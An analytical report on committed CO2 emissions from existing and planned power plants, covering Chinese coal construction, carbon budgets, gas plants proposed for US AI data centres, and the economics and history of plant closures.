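The world added an average of 33 GW of coal capacity a year in the 1990s, 66 GW a year in the 2000s and 89 GW a year from 2010 to 2012. At the height of China's boom, in 2005 and 2006, the remaining commitment of its power plants grew by nearly 14 Gt a year, about as much as all the world's power plants emitted in 2012. Growth slowed to about 5 Gt a year from 2010 to 2012.

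Tong and colleagues report that the world's committed emissions from all sectors grew by 9% a year from 2002 to 2014, which would have nearly tripled them. Other estimates suggest slower growth. Davis and Socolow found that commitments from power plants, which make up about half of the total, grew by 4% a year between 2000 and 2012. Growth of 9% a year from the 496 Gt estimated for 2009 would have brought the total to 763 Gt by 2014, well above the 658 Gt that Tong and colleagues found for 2018. Growth of 3% or 4% a year fits these figures better, although the studies used different methods.

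The boom left China with very young equipment, but growth in committed emissions can also stop quickly. China's committed emissions fell by 7% between 2014 and 2018 as expansion slowed, while those of the rest of the world continued to rise.

The slowdown did not last. China had power shortages in 2021 and 2022, and provincial governments responded by rapidly approving new coal plants. Many of these opened in 2025, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a non-profit that tracks energy projects. Later analyses attributed the shortages more to contradictory market signals and an unstable grid than to a lack of plants. The plants approved in response to about two years of shortages could still be running in the 2060s.

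China opened 78.1 GW of coal capacity in 2025, its most in a decade. The world opened 97.4 GW, a total exceeded only in 2015. Davis and Socolow calculated that coal plants commit 167 Mt of CO2 per gigawatt. At that rate, the world's new plants committed about 16 Gt, which is 11% of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C and under 2% of the budget for 2 °C.

If old and new plants are equally efficient, the construction ratio for Chinese coal can be calculated from electricity output instead of CO2 emissions. China's coal plants ran at 52% of capacity in 2025 and generated 5,757 terawatt-hours. Running at the same rate for 40 years, the new plants would generate about 14,200 terawatt-hours, or 2.5 times the fleet's 2025 output. So construction is slower relative to the size of the fleet than it was in the 2000s, but still fast enough to increase committed emissions if the plants run as usual.

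Building new coal plants may not lock in more emissions. China's coal capacity grew by 6% in 2025 while its coal-fired generation fell by 1.2%, because clean energy met all the growth in demand. The average capacity factor dropped from 56% to 52% in a single year, as the new plants mostly spread the same generation across more capacity.

By a rough calculation, the remaining commitment of China's coal plants fell slightly during 2025, despite the biggest expansion in ten years. Apart from the new plants, China has nearly 1,200 GW of coal capacity. Its average age is probably about 15 years, which leaves 25 years under the usual assumption of a 40-year lifetime. If these plants run at 52% of capacity instead of 56% for those 25 years and emit 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, they will emit about 9 Gt less than analysts would have expected a year earlier. The commitment also shrank by the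 roughly 5 Gt that the fleet emitted during the year. On these assumptions, the two reductions slightly outweigh the 13 Gt or so that the new plants would add.

That result holds only if the plants stay underused. The government justifies them as support for wind and solar power and as a safeguard for energy supply, and a plant that mostly stands in reserve emits little. But if demand for coal power recovers, the owners can run the plants harder, and committed emissions will grow again even without new construction. Capacity was a good guide to future emissions when new Chinese plants ran hard from the day they opened, but it now better indicates how much the country could emit.

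Coal capacity and generation are also diverging in India, though on a smaller scale. India's coal capacity grew by 3.8% in 2025, while its coal-fired generation fell by 2.9%. Few other countries are still building coal plants, and only 5% of the capacity under construction is outside China and India.

### How much room is left for new equipment

The same rate of construction does more harm when less of the carbon budget is uncommitted. In 2018, the remaining committed emissions from existing infrastructure already exceeded the 1.5 °C budgets, but they left 512 to 842 Gt of the 2 °C budgets for infrastructure not yet built.

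Tong and colleagues estimated that emissions would have fallen by 10.1% a year if nobody had built any new emitting equipment. Limiting warming to 2 °C required a fall of about 5% a year, and 1.5 °C required 13%. The world could therefore keep building for a while and still meet the 2 °C limit, but not the 1.5 °C limit. If developers had finished the power plants then proposed and nobody had built any other emitting equipment, including cars, boilers and factories, emissions would have fallen by 7.9% a year, still faster than 2 °C required.

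The required rate of emissions cuts has risen since 2018, when an even chance of staying below 2 °C required emissions to fall by 4.5% a year. Today's carbon budget of 1,035 Gt and fossil emissions of roughly 38 Gt a year imply a fall of about 7% a year. For 1.5 °C, the same formula now gives more than 50% a year.

The room shrinks even when new construction does no more than replace what old equipment emits, because those emissions come out of the budget. Approximately,

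years until the room runs out = (budget − remaining commitment) ÷ (annual emissions + yearly growth of the commitment)

Nobody has published an all-sector estimate of the commitment since 2018. If it is still 658 Gt, which would mean that the construction ratio for all equipment has averaged 1, the room under the 2 °C budget at the start of 2027 is 377 Gt. At 43.3 Gt of emissions a year, that room runs out in 2035. It runs out in 2033 if the commitment grows by 2% a year, and in 2039 if the commitment shrinks by 2% a year. It would also run out in 2033 if the budget were 100 Gt smaller, a change well within the range of past revisions.

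After such a date, a new plant that emits CO2 fits within the budget only if other equipment shuts down early, runs less or captures its emissions, or if somebody removes the CO2 from the air. Passing the date does not make it impossible to limit warming to 2 °C, and revising a single input can move the date by several years.

### Two deadlines for 2017

The IEA set the best-known deadline of this kind in its *World Energy Outlook* of 2011. It calculated that existing power plants, factories and buildings would emit four-fifths of the energy-related CO2 that its 2 °C scenario allowed up to 2035. Without stringent new action by 2017, the equipment in place by then would emit the whole allowance, so everything built afterwards would have to be zero-carbon. A year later the IEA said that rapid gains in energy efficiency could delay the deadline to 2022.

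New power plants committed far more emissions than the IEA's scenario allowed. Davis and Socolow calculated that, under a later version of the scenario, new gas plants could commit about 2 Gt a year between 2012 and 2020, while early closures or carbon capture had to cut the commitments of existing coal plants by 0.5 Gt a year. The gas plants that opened in 2012 committed about 5 Gt, and all the fossil-fuel plants that opened that year committed 19 Gt.

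Pfeiffer, Millar and colleagues arrived at the same year with a different method in *The "2°C capital stock" for electricity generation* (2016). They assumed that every other sector would cut its emissions in line with 2 °C, and calculated when the world's power plants would have committed all the CO2 left for electricity for a 50% chance of staying below that limit. On the trends of the time, this would happen in 2017. The same method later gave 2011, using a fuller list of plants and revised carbon budgets.

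By 2017 the world had not taken the action the IEA called for, and emissions have still not begun a lasting fall. Yet equipment in use at the end of 2018 would emit only about half of the 2 °C budget, according to Tong and colleagues' figures. The deadlines came so much earlier because of the limit each was based on.

The IEA counted only emissions up to 2035, along one scenario. But warming depends on total emissions over all years, so a world that emits more than the scenario allows by 2035 can still stay within the budget if it cuts faster afterwards. Pfeiffer and his co-authors counted emissions over all years but allowed power plants only a small share of the total budget. In the later version of their calculation, that share was about 14%, before adding an allowance for CO2 removed by power plants that burn plant matter and capture the emissions. The 358 Gt that Tong and colleagues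 attribute to electricity is 24–31% of the 2 °C budgets, so whether it is too much depends on how much the rest of the economy needs. Smith and colleagues objected to fixed shares for this reason.

There is a good case for giving power plants a small share of the carbon budget, since electricity is easier to clean up than steel or aviation, and whatever power plants use is unavailable to sectors with fewer options. With a small share, both warnings were sound in one respect: anyone who built an ordinary coal plant after 2017 was relying on somebody to close or idle other equipment later. They were less sound as claims that the target would become unreachable, because owners could always run plants less, and in China they have begun to.

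### Plans that developers drop

Some estimates add proposed plants to existing ones, which makes construction look faster than it is. Tong and colleagues' estimate of future emissions from proposed coal plants was roughly 50 to 100 Gt lower than two estimates from about two years earlier. The drop equalled 10% to 20% of the 1.5 °C carbon budget at the time, and they attribute it to cancellations.

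Cancellations were numerous, but they can't account for the whole range. The two earlier estimates differed by 60 Gt even though they were for nearly the same date, so at least part of the larger drop comes from differences in data and method.

Most places have also cut back their plans for new coal plants over the long run. Türkiye had more than 70 proposed coal plants in 2015 and now has one. The number of countries with coal plants proposed or under construction fell from 75 in 2014 to 32 in 2025. But the global total can grow again when one large country changes course. Proposed coal capacity worldwide was 579 GW at the end of 2018, and Global Energy Monitor counted 710 GW at the end of 2025, over 500 GW of it in China. At 167 Mt per gigawatt, those plants would commit nearly 120 Gt if developers completed them all.

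Gas proposals turn over in a similar way. Martos, Ajaz and colleagues (2023), in *Gas Glut 2023*, found that developers had cancelled 81 GW of gas projects in the previous year. New proposals more than replaced these, so the total in development rose by 13% to 783 GW.

The rules for keeping a project list also affect the count. Global Energy Monitor lists a project as "announced" once it has been publicly reported, even if the developer has not applied for a permit or looked for land or money. If the developer then takes no action and gives no updates, the researchers keep the project on the active list for two years before moving it to "shelved", and mark it "cancelled" after four. A surge in speculative announcements therefore raises the total immediately, and the total is slow to fall if those projects stall.

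A fairer estimate multiplies a proposal's lifetime emissions by the chance that the developer will complete it. That chance is high once construction is under way and may be very low for a project that has only been announced. Until construction starts, the emissions are better described as planned than as committed.

### Gas plants for AI data centres

The gap between plans and commitments is now especially large in the United States, where developers are proposing gas plants to supply the data centres that train and run AI. Global Energy Monitor's *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world for new gas* (2026) counted 252 GW of American gas capacity in development at the start of the year, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. More than a third of that capacity would power data centres on site. e-mc2.gr's *US leads record global surge in gas-fired power driven by AI demands*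 puts the lifetime emissions of the American projects at 12.1 Gt.

Six months later, in August, the total had grown by half, to 378 GW (Martos, 2026). Building all of it would enlarge the country's gas fleet by two-thirds and cost over $647 billion. Plants meant mainly for data centres made up 189 GW of the total, up from 97 GW at the end of 2025 (Down To Earth, *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled*, 2026). This growth accounts for almost three-quarters of the overall increase.

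*Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) gives annual emissions for a separate list of 99 proposed on-site plants from the research firm BloombergNEF. The plants have a combined capacity of 126 GW and would emit about 318 Mt a year, a fifth of what the American power industry emitted in 2025. Many of them must also be among the 189 GW, so adding the two counts would count those plants twice.

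The published totals rest on very different ideas of how the plants will run. Dividing each by its capacity makes this visible.

| Gas plants | Capacity | Published estimate | Lifetime emissions per GW | Running that would produce this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened worldwide, 2000–2012 | – | 83 Mt per GW | 83 Mt | 40 years at 35% of capacity, 0.66 tonnes per MWh |
| Proposed worldwide, 2023 | 783 GW | 41.2 Gt over their lives | 53 Mt | 40 years at 38%, 0.4 tonnes per MWh |
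| Proposed in the US, January 2026 | 252 GW | 12.1 Gt over their lives | 48 Mt | 40 years at 34%, 0.4 tonnes per MWh |
| 99 US data-centre plants, August 2026 | 126 GW | 318 Mt a year | 101 Mt | 40 years at 60%, 0.48 tonnes per MWh |

For the two middle rows, the last column gives just one of the combinations that would fit. The American figure would also fit an efficient plant that runs at 46% of capacity for 30 years. Global Energy Monitor's *Global Coal Plant Tracker methodology* assumes 40 years of operation and a world-average capacity factor for coal plants, and a similar rule for gas would explain the low figures. In the last row, the 60% is what Day and Chediak took as the industry average, but the 40 years is added here for comparison.

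The 99 data-centre plants would emit 12.7 Gt over 40 years. This is slightly more than the estimate for the entire American pipeline in January, which had twice their capacity, so at least one of the two estimates must be a poor guide to these plants' emissions.

The higher figure for annual emissions is more convincing. Data centres need power day and night, so a plant that serves one will probably run more than the average gas plant, and it will often be less efficient. The most efficient gas plants, called combined-cycle plants, use a turbine's waste heat to generate more electricity, but large turbines have waiting lists of several years. Developers are therefore ordering engines and small turbines, which they can install much sooner. Martos found that engines and simple turbines make up nearly half of the proposed gas capacity for data centres, compared with 17% of other gas projects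 worldwide.

Emissions estimates based on air permits are higher still. Two plants planned in west Texas for Amazon and Microsoft could generate a combined total of more than 10 GW and emit up to 45 Mt of CO2 equivalent a year, according to filings that Day and Chediak cite. That is up to 4.5 Mt per gigawatt, compared with 2.5 Mt in their own estimate for the 99 plants. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* reports permits for a handful of Texas projects totaling more than 100 million tons a year. But a permit sets the maximum a plant may emit, and applicants have good reason to request a limit high enough to run at full power all year.

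The 40-year life is harder to defend. Many developers are building their own plants because a grid connection would take years. Once the connection arrives, the owner might keep the plant only as a backup, or run it for decades and sell its power to the grid. The plant also depends on a single customer in a young industry. No comparable plants are old enough to show which outcome is usual. The table below applies different lifetimes and different shares of plants built to the 318 Mt a year.

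| Share of the 126 GW that developers complete | 10 years of operation | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 0.8 Gt | 1.6 Gt | 3.2 Gt |
| half | 1.6 Gt | 3.2 Gt | 6.4 Gt |
| all | 3.2 Gt | 6.4 Gt | 12.7 Gt |

The true figure could be a small fraction of the headline figure, and the share of projects completed matters as much as their lifetime. Michael Thomas, founder of the research company Cleanview, told Axios in *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* that about 30% of proposed American gas projects have reached operation in the past. He expects 20% to 25% this time because so many depend on uncertain data-centre projects.

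There are good reasons for that doubt. More than half of the gas projects tied to data centres have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no planned start year. Martos also points to uncertain financing, public opposition and local bans on new data centres. In Texas, which has about a third of the pipeline, the governor has announced a pause in approving data centres. The data-centre plants are also less advanced, with 16.9 GW of the planned 189 GW (9%) under construction, compared with about 35 GW of the other 189 GW in the American pipeline (19%).

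Estimates based on demand or construction are lower. S&P Global estimated in 2024 that data centres could raise American gas demand by up to 6 billion cubic feet a day by 2030 (cited in CleanTechnica, 2026). Burning that much gas would emit about 120 Mt a year, little more than a third of the 318 Mt, although S&P's forecast predates most of the boom. Jalopnik's *Analysis Shows All Those Data Centers Under Construction Will Output As Much* reports an estimate of 101.5 million tons a year for the 60 largest data centres under construction. These figures don't establish how much developers will build, but they suggest that the firmer part of the forecast is nearer 100 than 300 Mt a year.

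If 30% of the 378 GW pipeline opened over ten years, the United States would add about 11 GW of gas capacity a year, which Thomas notes is only slightly above the average from 2005 to 2024. At 48 to 101 Mt per gigawatt, each year's new plants would commit 0.5 to 1.1 Gt, compared with the 1.5 Gt that American power plants emitted in 2025. The construction ratio would be between 0.4 and 0.7, so the remaining commitment from the country's power plants would still fall. If developers completed the entire pipeline in ten years, the ratio would be between 1.2 and 2.6 and the commitment would grow.

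By comparison, the coal plants that China opened in 2025 will emit about 13 Gt if they run at the current average rate for 40 years. That is at least 11 times the emissions committed by a year of American gas construction at Thomas's historical rate. So far, data centres have changed the direction of American plans much more than the world's committed emissions.

The last American gas boom is a useful precedent. It began around 1998 and raised the remaining committed emissions of the country's power plants for about five years, after which the total resumed its decline. But the new plants kept running after the boom ended, and in 2018 gas still accounted for most of the remaining committed emissions from American power plants.

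The 52 GW of gas capacity under construction, for data centres and other customers together, is the part of the present boom that most resembles a commitment. If developers finish the plants and run them for 40 years, they will emit between 2.5 and 5.3 Gt, not counting methane leaks. Data-centre demand can also add to committed emissions without any construction, by keeping old coal plants open.

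## What determines when a plant closes

A power station has no built-in end date. Its owners can keep replacing boiler tubes, turbine blades and pumps for as long as the work seems worth paying for, so its lifetime depends more on business decisions than on wear. Analysts of committed emissions have to guess those decisions decades ahead, and small differences between guesses change their estimates considerably. For the world's coal plants, *Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) cites committed emissions of 206 Gt if the plants run for 40 years and 296 Gt if they run for 50.

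### The closure rule

An owner who wants to make money keeps a plant running as long as its revenue covers its avoidable costs, which are those that would stop if the plant closed. These include fuel, wages, insurance and routine maintenance, but not the construction loan, which the owner has to repay either way.

The 1-gigawatt coal plant from the earlier example generates 4.64 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year at 53% of capacity. Suppose coal and other costs that rise with output come to $25 per MWh, while staff, insurance and maintenance cost $46.4 million a year, or $10 per MWh. The avoidable cost is $35 per MWh. Repaying the loan adds $20, which brings the full cost to $55. If electricity sells for $40, nobody would build another plant like it. But the owner keeps the existing plant open, because it earns $5 per MWh more than its avoidable cost, or about $23 million a year.

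A competitor that has not been built yet must also recover its construction costs, so it can push the old plant out of the market only if its full cost is below $35. A wind farm with enough storage to do the same job for $45 would easily undercut a new coal plant, but not the existing one.

A carbon price, a major repair or a fall in running hours can turn the old plant's profit into a loss.

| What changes | Price received per MWh | Avoidable cost per MWh | Result for the year |
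|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40 | $35 | +$23 million |
| Carbon price of $20 a tonne, gas plants set the electricity price | $48 | $53 | −$23 million |
| $100 million repair, five years of use left, 8% interest | $40 | $40.40 | −$2 million |
| Plant runs at 30% of capacity, same average price | $40 | $43 | −$7 million |
| Plant runs at 30% of capacity, in expensive hours only | $50 | $43 | +$19 million |

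The coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes per MWh, so a carbon price of $20 adds $18 to its costs. The price of electricity rises too, because other plants also pay. If gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per MWh set the market price, it goes up by $8, and the coal plant is only $10 worse off. In general,

carbon price that closes the plant = profit per MWh ÷ (its emissions per MWh − those of the plant that sets the price)

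Here that is 5 ÷ 0.5, or $10 a tonne. If equally dirty coal plants set the electricity price, costs and revenue rise together, and the carbon price closes no plants until a cleaner competitor enters the market. The $45 wind farm would undercut the coal plant once the carbon price passed $11 a tonne.

The owner can avoid the $100 million repair cost until the work begins. After that, it is a sunk cost like the original loan. At 8% interest, the repair takes about five and a half years of profits to pay off, so an owner who expects the plant to have only five years left will close it when the repair falls due. An owner who has just paid for the repair has little reason to close the plant for years.

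Running less raises the cost of each unit of electricity, because fewer sales have to cover the same wages and insurance. At a price of $40, the example plant loses money below about 35% of capacity. But a plant that runs less can usually choose the hours when electricity is expensive. At an average price of $50, it breaks even at 21% of capacity, and a payment for standing ready would lower that threshold further.

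Many owners receive a price set by a regulator or a contract instead of a market, so the regulator or the buyer compares the costs. The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan went through such a process. Bridge Michigan's *Trump admin extends order to keep Michigan coal plant open* reports that Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, bought a gas plant and other supplies to replace it and expected the switch to save customers $600 million. Once Consumers had paid for the gas plant, that money was sunk too, and Campbell had to compete with only the gas plant's running cost.

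### Why owners wait

The rule is simple when the owner knows next year's prices. But when prices are uncertain, it can pay to delay a decision that would be expensive to reverse, as the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Closing a plant is expensive to reverse because the staff leave, permits lapse and the machinery deteriorates.

An owner can gain by keeping a loss-making plant open to see whether prices improve. Suppose a plant will lose $10 million this year. For the five years after that, it will either earn $10 million a year or lose $30 million a year, with equal chances. If it stays open throughout, it loses an average of $10 million a year. But an owner who waits a year can close the plant if prices turn out badly and keep it running if they turn out well. Waiting costs $10 million and brings an even chance of earning $50 million,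 which is worth $25 million on average. Ignoring interest, the owner gains $15 million on average by waiting instead of closing today.

The gain from waiting comes entirely from uncertainty. If the plant were sure to lose $10 million every year, waiting would waste money. Wider price swings around the same average would make waiting worth more, because the owner can avoid most of the losses by closing if prices are bad and keep all of the profit if they are good.

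By the same logic, a carbon tax that the next government may repeal closes fewer plants than an equal tax that owners expect to last. A developer who is unsure about future prices also has a reason to put off building the wind farm, and that delay helps keep the old plant open.

Owners can sometimes keep the option of running a plant later more cheaply by shutting it down without dismantling it. Orlando's public utility planned to do this with a coal unit at its Stanton plant in June 2026, but the US Department of Energy ordered the utility to keep the unit available, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026). Governments also value this option. E&E News' *The world is using coal as a cushion* cites Global Energy Monitor's finding that countries are keeping old coal plants "as a form of system insurance".

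### How long plants have lasted

Tong and colleagues found that coal units closed at an average age of 36 years. Global Energy Monitor's *Global coal phaseout* gives a similar average of about 35, with higher averages for the United States and the European Union and lower ones for Asia. *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* (Edianto, Trencher and colleagues, 2023) puts the average at roughly 40 for more recent closures, from 2010 to 2021.

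The age at which coal units close varies widely between countries. Units that closed after 2000 had lasted an average of 32 years in Austria, 36 in the Netherlands, 44 in Britain and 48 in Italy, according to Jewell and colleagues. In China the average is about 20 years, largely because the authorities closed small, dirty plants to improve local air quality.

These figures cover only plants that have closed, so they can badly understate how long the remaining ones will last. Suppose a country opened ten plants in 1968 and ten more in 1998. By 2018, two plants from each group had closed at age 15, and four of the older group had closed at 40. The other four older plants were still running at 50, and the other eight younger ones at 20. The eight closed plants lasted 27.5 years on average, but that average leaves out the twelve plants still running.

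A better method is to calculate, for each age, the share of plants reaching that age that closed at it. All 20 plants reached 15 and four closed at that age, so 80% survived it. Eight plants have reached 40 so far and four closed at that age, so half survived it. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a 40% chance that a new plant will last beyond 40 years. Even if the four oldest plants closed tomorrow, the average lifetime by this method would be 39 years.

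The distortion is worst where most plants are young, as in China, because a plant that opened after 2004 could not have reached 40 by 2018. Some of the recent rise in lifetimes may have the same cause. As plants built in the 1960s and 1970s age, closures at 50 or 60 become possible and raise the average. Power Progress' *59GW of coal-fired power to go offline by 2035 in U.S* reports that the average operating American coal unit was 45 years old by the time the country's coal capacity had fallen to 212 GW. That is older than the average closed unit in most of these records.

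This is also a reason to doubt the most detailed forecast of closures. Edianto and colleagues trained a statistical model on 1,697 coal units that closed between 2010 and 2020, using each unit's emissions and 13 facts about its country, such as fuel prices and the share of renewable power. They then applied it to 6,541 units in operation or under construction. The model predicts that 63% of them will close earlier than the historical average and emit 38% less CO2 in total than past lifetimes would imply.

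But the model was trained only on units that closed, so it had no examples of units that stayed open under similar conditions. Its strongest predictor outside China was a unit's annual emissions, which also depend on the unit's size. Edianto and colleagues take this result to mean that countries close their most polluting units first. Another possible explanation is that larger units tend to be newer, so any that had closed by 2020 were bound to be fairly young. The study is more useful for identifying the conditions that accompanied past closures than for forecasting closure dates.

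### Britain's coal exit

Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012 and 9% in 2016. The last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed in September 2024 after about 56 years of operation.

Several pressures came at once. European rules required plants that exceeded limits on sulphur and other pollutants either to install cleaning equipment or to run for no more than 20,000 further hours and close by the end of 2015. For an old plant, installing the equipment was like a major repair, and many owners chose to close instead. From 2013 the government charged power companies for carbon on top of the European carbon price, and by 2015 this extra charge had reached £18 a tonne. At the emission rates in the example above, it added £16 per MWh to the cost of coal power and £7 per MWh to the cost of gas power. Gas was also becoming cheaper, wind and solar power were growing, and demand for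 electricity was falling. Drax, the largest coal plant, converted most of its units to burn wood.

The government announced in November 2015 that it intended to end coal power by 2025, and later moved the deadline to October 2024. Coal power was already well into its decline by 2015, so the pledge probably did more to discourage owners from waiting for better prices than to start that decline.

Jewell and colleagues found that Britain still had 15.3 GW of coal capacity in 2019, with an average age of 47 years. Coal supplied only about 2% of the country's electricity that year, so the plants ran at well under a tenth of capacity. Emissions fell mainly because owners ran their plants less, and most of the fall came years before the last closures.

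The 40-year rule would have forecast these emissions fairly well, even though it would have been wrong about when many of the plants closed. The plants still open in 2019 dated from about 1972 on average, so they turned 40 in about 2012. Under the rule, they would have closed over the next five years, removing most of Britain's coal power by 2017. Coal generation did collapse at roughly that time, but many of the plants stayed open as a reserve.

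Britain was also an easier case than most. It helped found the Powering Past Coal Alliance, a group of governments that pledge to end coal power. Jewell and colleagues compared the members with other countries and found that they tended to be richer, with more transparent governments, older plants and less dependence on coal. They estimated that the members' pledges would avoid 1.6 Gt of CO2, about 1/150 of the committed emissions of the world's coal plants. The estimate ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 Gt depending on whether the plants would otherwise have lasted 30 or 50 years. Most members planned to close their plants near the end of their usual lives. The Netherlands was the exception, pledging to close three plants when they were about 15 years old.

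### American closures and their postponement

The United States closed far more coal capacity in this period than Britain had in total, and did so without a national deadline. EconoFact attributes the closure of more than 80 GW to market conditions and environmental regulation, helped by flat electricity demand and state requirements for renewable power. Demand is now rising, and closures have slowed.

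Owners of U.S. coal plants closed 13.7 GW of capacity in 2022 but only 2.6 GW in 2025, the least in 15 years, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. At the start of 2025, owners had planned to close 8.5 GW that year, but they postponed 4.8 GW of these closures and cancelled another 1.1 GW (EIA, *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least*, 2026).

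Federal orders account for much of the difference. Since May 2025, the Department of Energy has used emergency powers to make owners keep plants available past their closing dates, for up to 90 days at a time, with renewals. The orders issued in 2025 covered 3.2 GW of coal capacity. The owners of three other plants, totaling 2.2 GW, chose to postpone closure. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, report that owners cite expected demand growth, reliability concerns and the federal actions.

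The Department of Energy says that more than 17 GW of coal capacity avoided closure in 2025. That is nearly three times the capacity EIA lists for 2025 closures that were postponed or cancelled, so the department's figure presumably includes plants that were due to close later.

Campbell was the first plant ordered to stay open. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the Energy Department had exceeded its authority there, because the law provides only a "narrow, last-resort backstop" for real emergencies (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). Two months later the department issued its seventh order for the plant and asked the full court to rehear the case (Daly, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, 2026). Consumers Energy says it has spent more than $300 million keeping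 Campbell open (Walton, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, 2026).

Six plants, one of which burns oil and gas, were ordered in 2025 to delay closure, but they have not run much. Howland (2026), in *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing*, found that two of them generated nothing in the first quarter of 2026. Another was out of service for repairs by June. The department argues that the plants matter in extreme weather, and Campbell did supply over 650 megawatts every day during the winter storms of late January 2026. But this does not show that Campbell prevented a blackout, since other plants might have met the demand. A plant that runs mainly in cold spells also adds little to the year's emissions.

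Emissions rose because coal plants across the country were used more heavily. Their output rose by 13% in 2025, and IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) puts the resulting increase in the power sector's emissions at 4.3%. The two main causes, according to Bittle's *Data centers are slowing America’s shift away from coal*, were growth in demand, partly from data centres, and a rise in the price of gas relative to coal. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of AI data centres, utilities almost doubled their coal generation. It is unclear how much of the national increase came from data centres and how much from the price of gas. The two interact, because higher demand also brings more expensive plants into use.

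The increase was short-lived. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that American coal consumption will fall from 451 million short tons in 2025 to 419 million in 2026 and 398 million in 2027, below the 411 million of 2024. New wind and solar plants account for part of the fall, and gas for power plants was 9% cheaper in mid-2026 than a year earlier. Data-centre demand kept growing, so the price of gas must have been an important cause.

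Postponed closures may have longer-lasting effects, because a plant that stays open can run at high output again the next time gas becomes expensive. Owners plan to close 13 GW of coal capacity by the end of 2027, but in 2025 they carried out less than a third of their planned closures. Argus Media (2026) reports that in April 2026 a Wisconsin utility again delayed closing two units at Oak Creek, having already moved the date from 2025 to 2026.

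Such delays also affect gas plants, and they predate the present administration. EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026) describes two old gas plants in California, Alamitos and Huntington Beach, whose closing date has moved from 2020 to 2023 and now to 2026. Both stayed open to support the grid, although more efficient gas plants now stand on the same sites.

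### Testing the 40-year rule

American coal plants are old enough to test the rule directly. Tong and colleagues assumed that coal units close by age 40, and that those already older than that in 2018 would close within five years. Under these assumptions, no American coal unit over 40 should still be open.

Three-quarters of US coal capacity is more than 40 years old, according to Carbon Brief's *Trump has overseen larger coal decline than any other US president*. EIA's figures imply total capacity of about 171 GW at the end of 2025, so nearly 130 GW is still open that the 40-year rule would have closed. Under the rule, only about 43 GW would remain open, plus any younger units that owners have closed early.

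Some of the 130 GW turned 40 after 2018, and no published figure separates that capacity from what was already past 40 in 2018. The older group must have been large, since the average American coal plant was 39.6 years old that year. It includes two of Campbell's three units, which opened in 1962 and 1967, according to NRDC's *Forcing Michigan’s Coal Plant to Stay Open Was Just the Beginning*, so under the rule both would have closed by the end of 2023.

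The error in emissions is smaller than the error in capacity. American coal plants generated about 730 terawatt-hours in 2025, just under half of what they could have produced. If units over 40 years old generated three-quarters of this electricity, they emitted roughly 0.5 Gt, probably less, because old units tend to run less. Ten years at that rate would add 5 Gt to the 57 Gt that Tong and colleagues attributed to all American equipment.

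A longer fixed lifetime would fit the American record better, but it still would not explain why the closure rate changes. Owners closed 6.5% of coal capacity in 2022 and 1.5% in 2025. At the 2022 rate, the average plant would have about 15 years left, and at the 2025 rate about 67. If age were the main cause, the closure rate should have risen as the plants grew older. Instead it followed demand and politics, which past lifetimes cannot predict.

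The American result is also a poor guide to the world total, which depends far more on China's young plants. The typical coal plant operating in China in 2018 will turn 40 in about 2047. Owners may keep such plants running much longer than 40 years, as they have in Britain and the United States, but many Chinese plants have closed at half that age.

There appears to be no study that compares an estimate of committed emissions with what the same equipment later emitted. Davis and Socolow's corrections for early and late closures checked only the lifetimes. The first worldwide estimate, which covered equipment existing in 2009, is now old enough to check. Researchers could check it for American power plants using the Environmental Protection Agency's published measurements of CO2 emissions from each unit. National emissions totals would not be enough, because they also include equipment built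 since. A study using the unit records would need to report errors in lifetimes and running hours separately, because plants that last longer than expected but run less can make a poor forecast look accurate.

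## What it costs to close plants early

An owner can close a coal plant at any age if somebody is willing to bear the loss, so one way to measure lock-in is by the money lost for each tonne of CO2 that early closure prevents.

Tong and colleagues provide the figures for a rough calculation of the cost. They estimated both the committed emissions of the world's equipment in 2018 and its remaining value, which is what it had cost to build or buy minus depreciation.

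| Equipment | Value in 2018 | Remaining commitment | Value per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and industry | $5 trillion | 519 Gt | about $10 |
| Transport | about $15 trillion | 64 Gt | about $230 |
| Buildings, farming and other | about $2 trillion | 74 Gt | about $30 |

Vehicles hold two-thirds of the value but account for only a tenth of the emissions, so scrapping them early is an expensive way to avoid CO2. Erickson estimated that early replacement would require a carbon price of about $30 for coal plants and over $1,000 for cars. Tong and colleagues concluded that early closures would be most cost-effective among power plants and factories, especially in China, which has 46% of those two sectors' committed emissions.

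The $10 figure is probably too low, because power units over 40 years old count as worthless and the value for industry includes only cement works, steelworks and boilers, although the industrial emissions come from every kind of factory.

Closing an older plant costs less but also avoids fewer emissions, so the cost per tonne changes little with age. Suppose the 1-gigawatt example plant cost $1 billion and loses value evenly over 40 years, down to a final 5%. At age 12 it is worth $715 million and has 117 Mt left to emit, or about $6 a tonne. At age 28 it is worth $335 million and has 50 Mt left, or about $7 a tonne.

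### What the write-off leaves out

Closing a plant early costs its owner the revenue the plant would have earned minus the costs that closing avoids, not the plant's depreciated value. The example plant sells electricity at $40 per MWh and has avoidable costs of $35, so closing it costs the owner $5 per MWh, or about $6 per tonne of CO2. The owner still owes lenders $20 per MWh after the closure, but was already $15 short of covering that while the plant ran.

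If a wind farm with storage replaces the plant at $45 per MWh, customers pay $5 per MWh more than before. The owner bears another $5, so the full cost is $10 per MWh, or $11 a tonne. New power lines would add to this cost.

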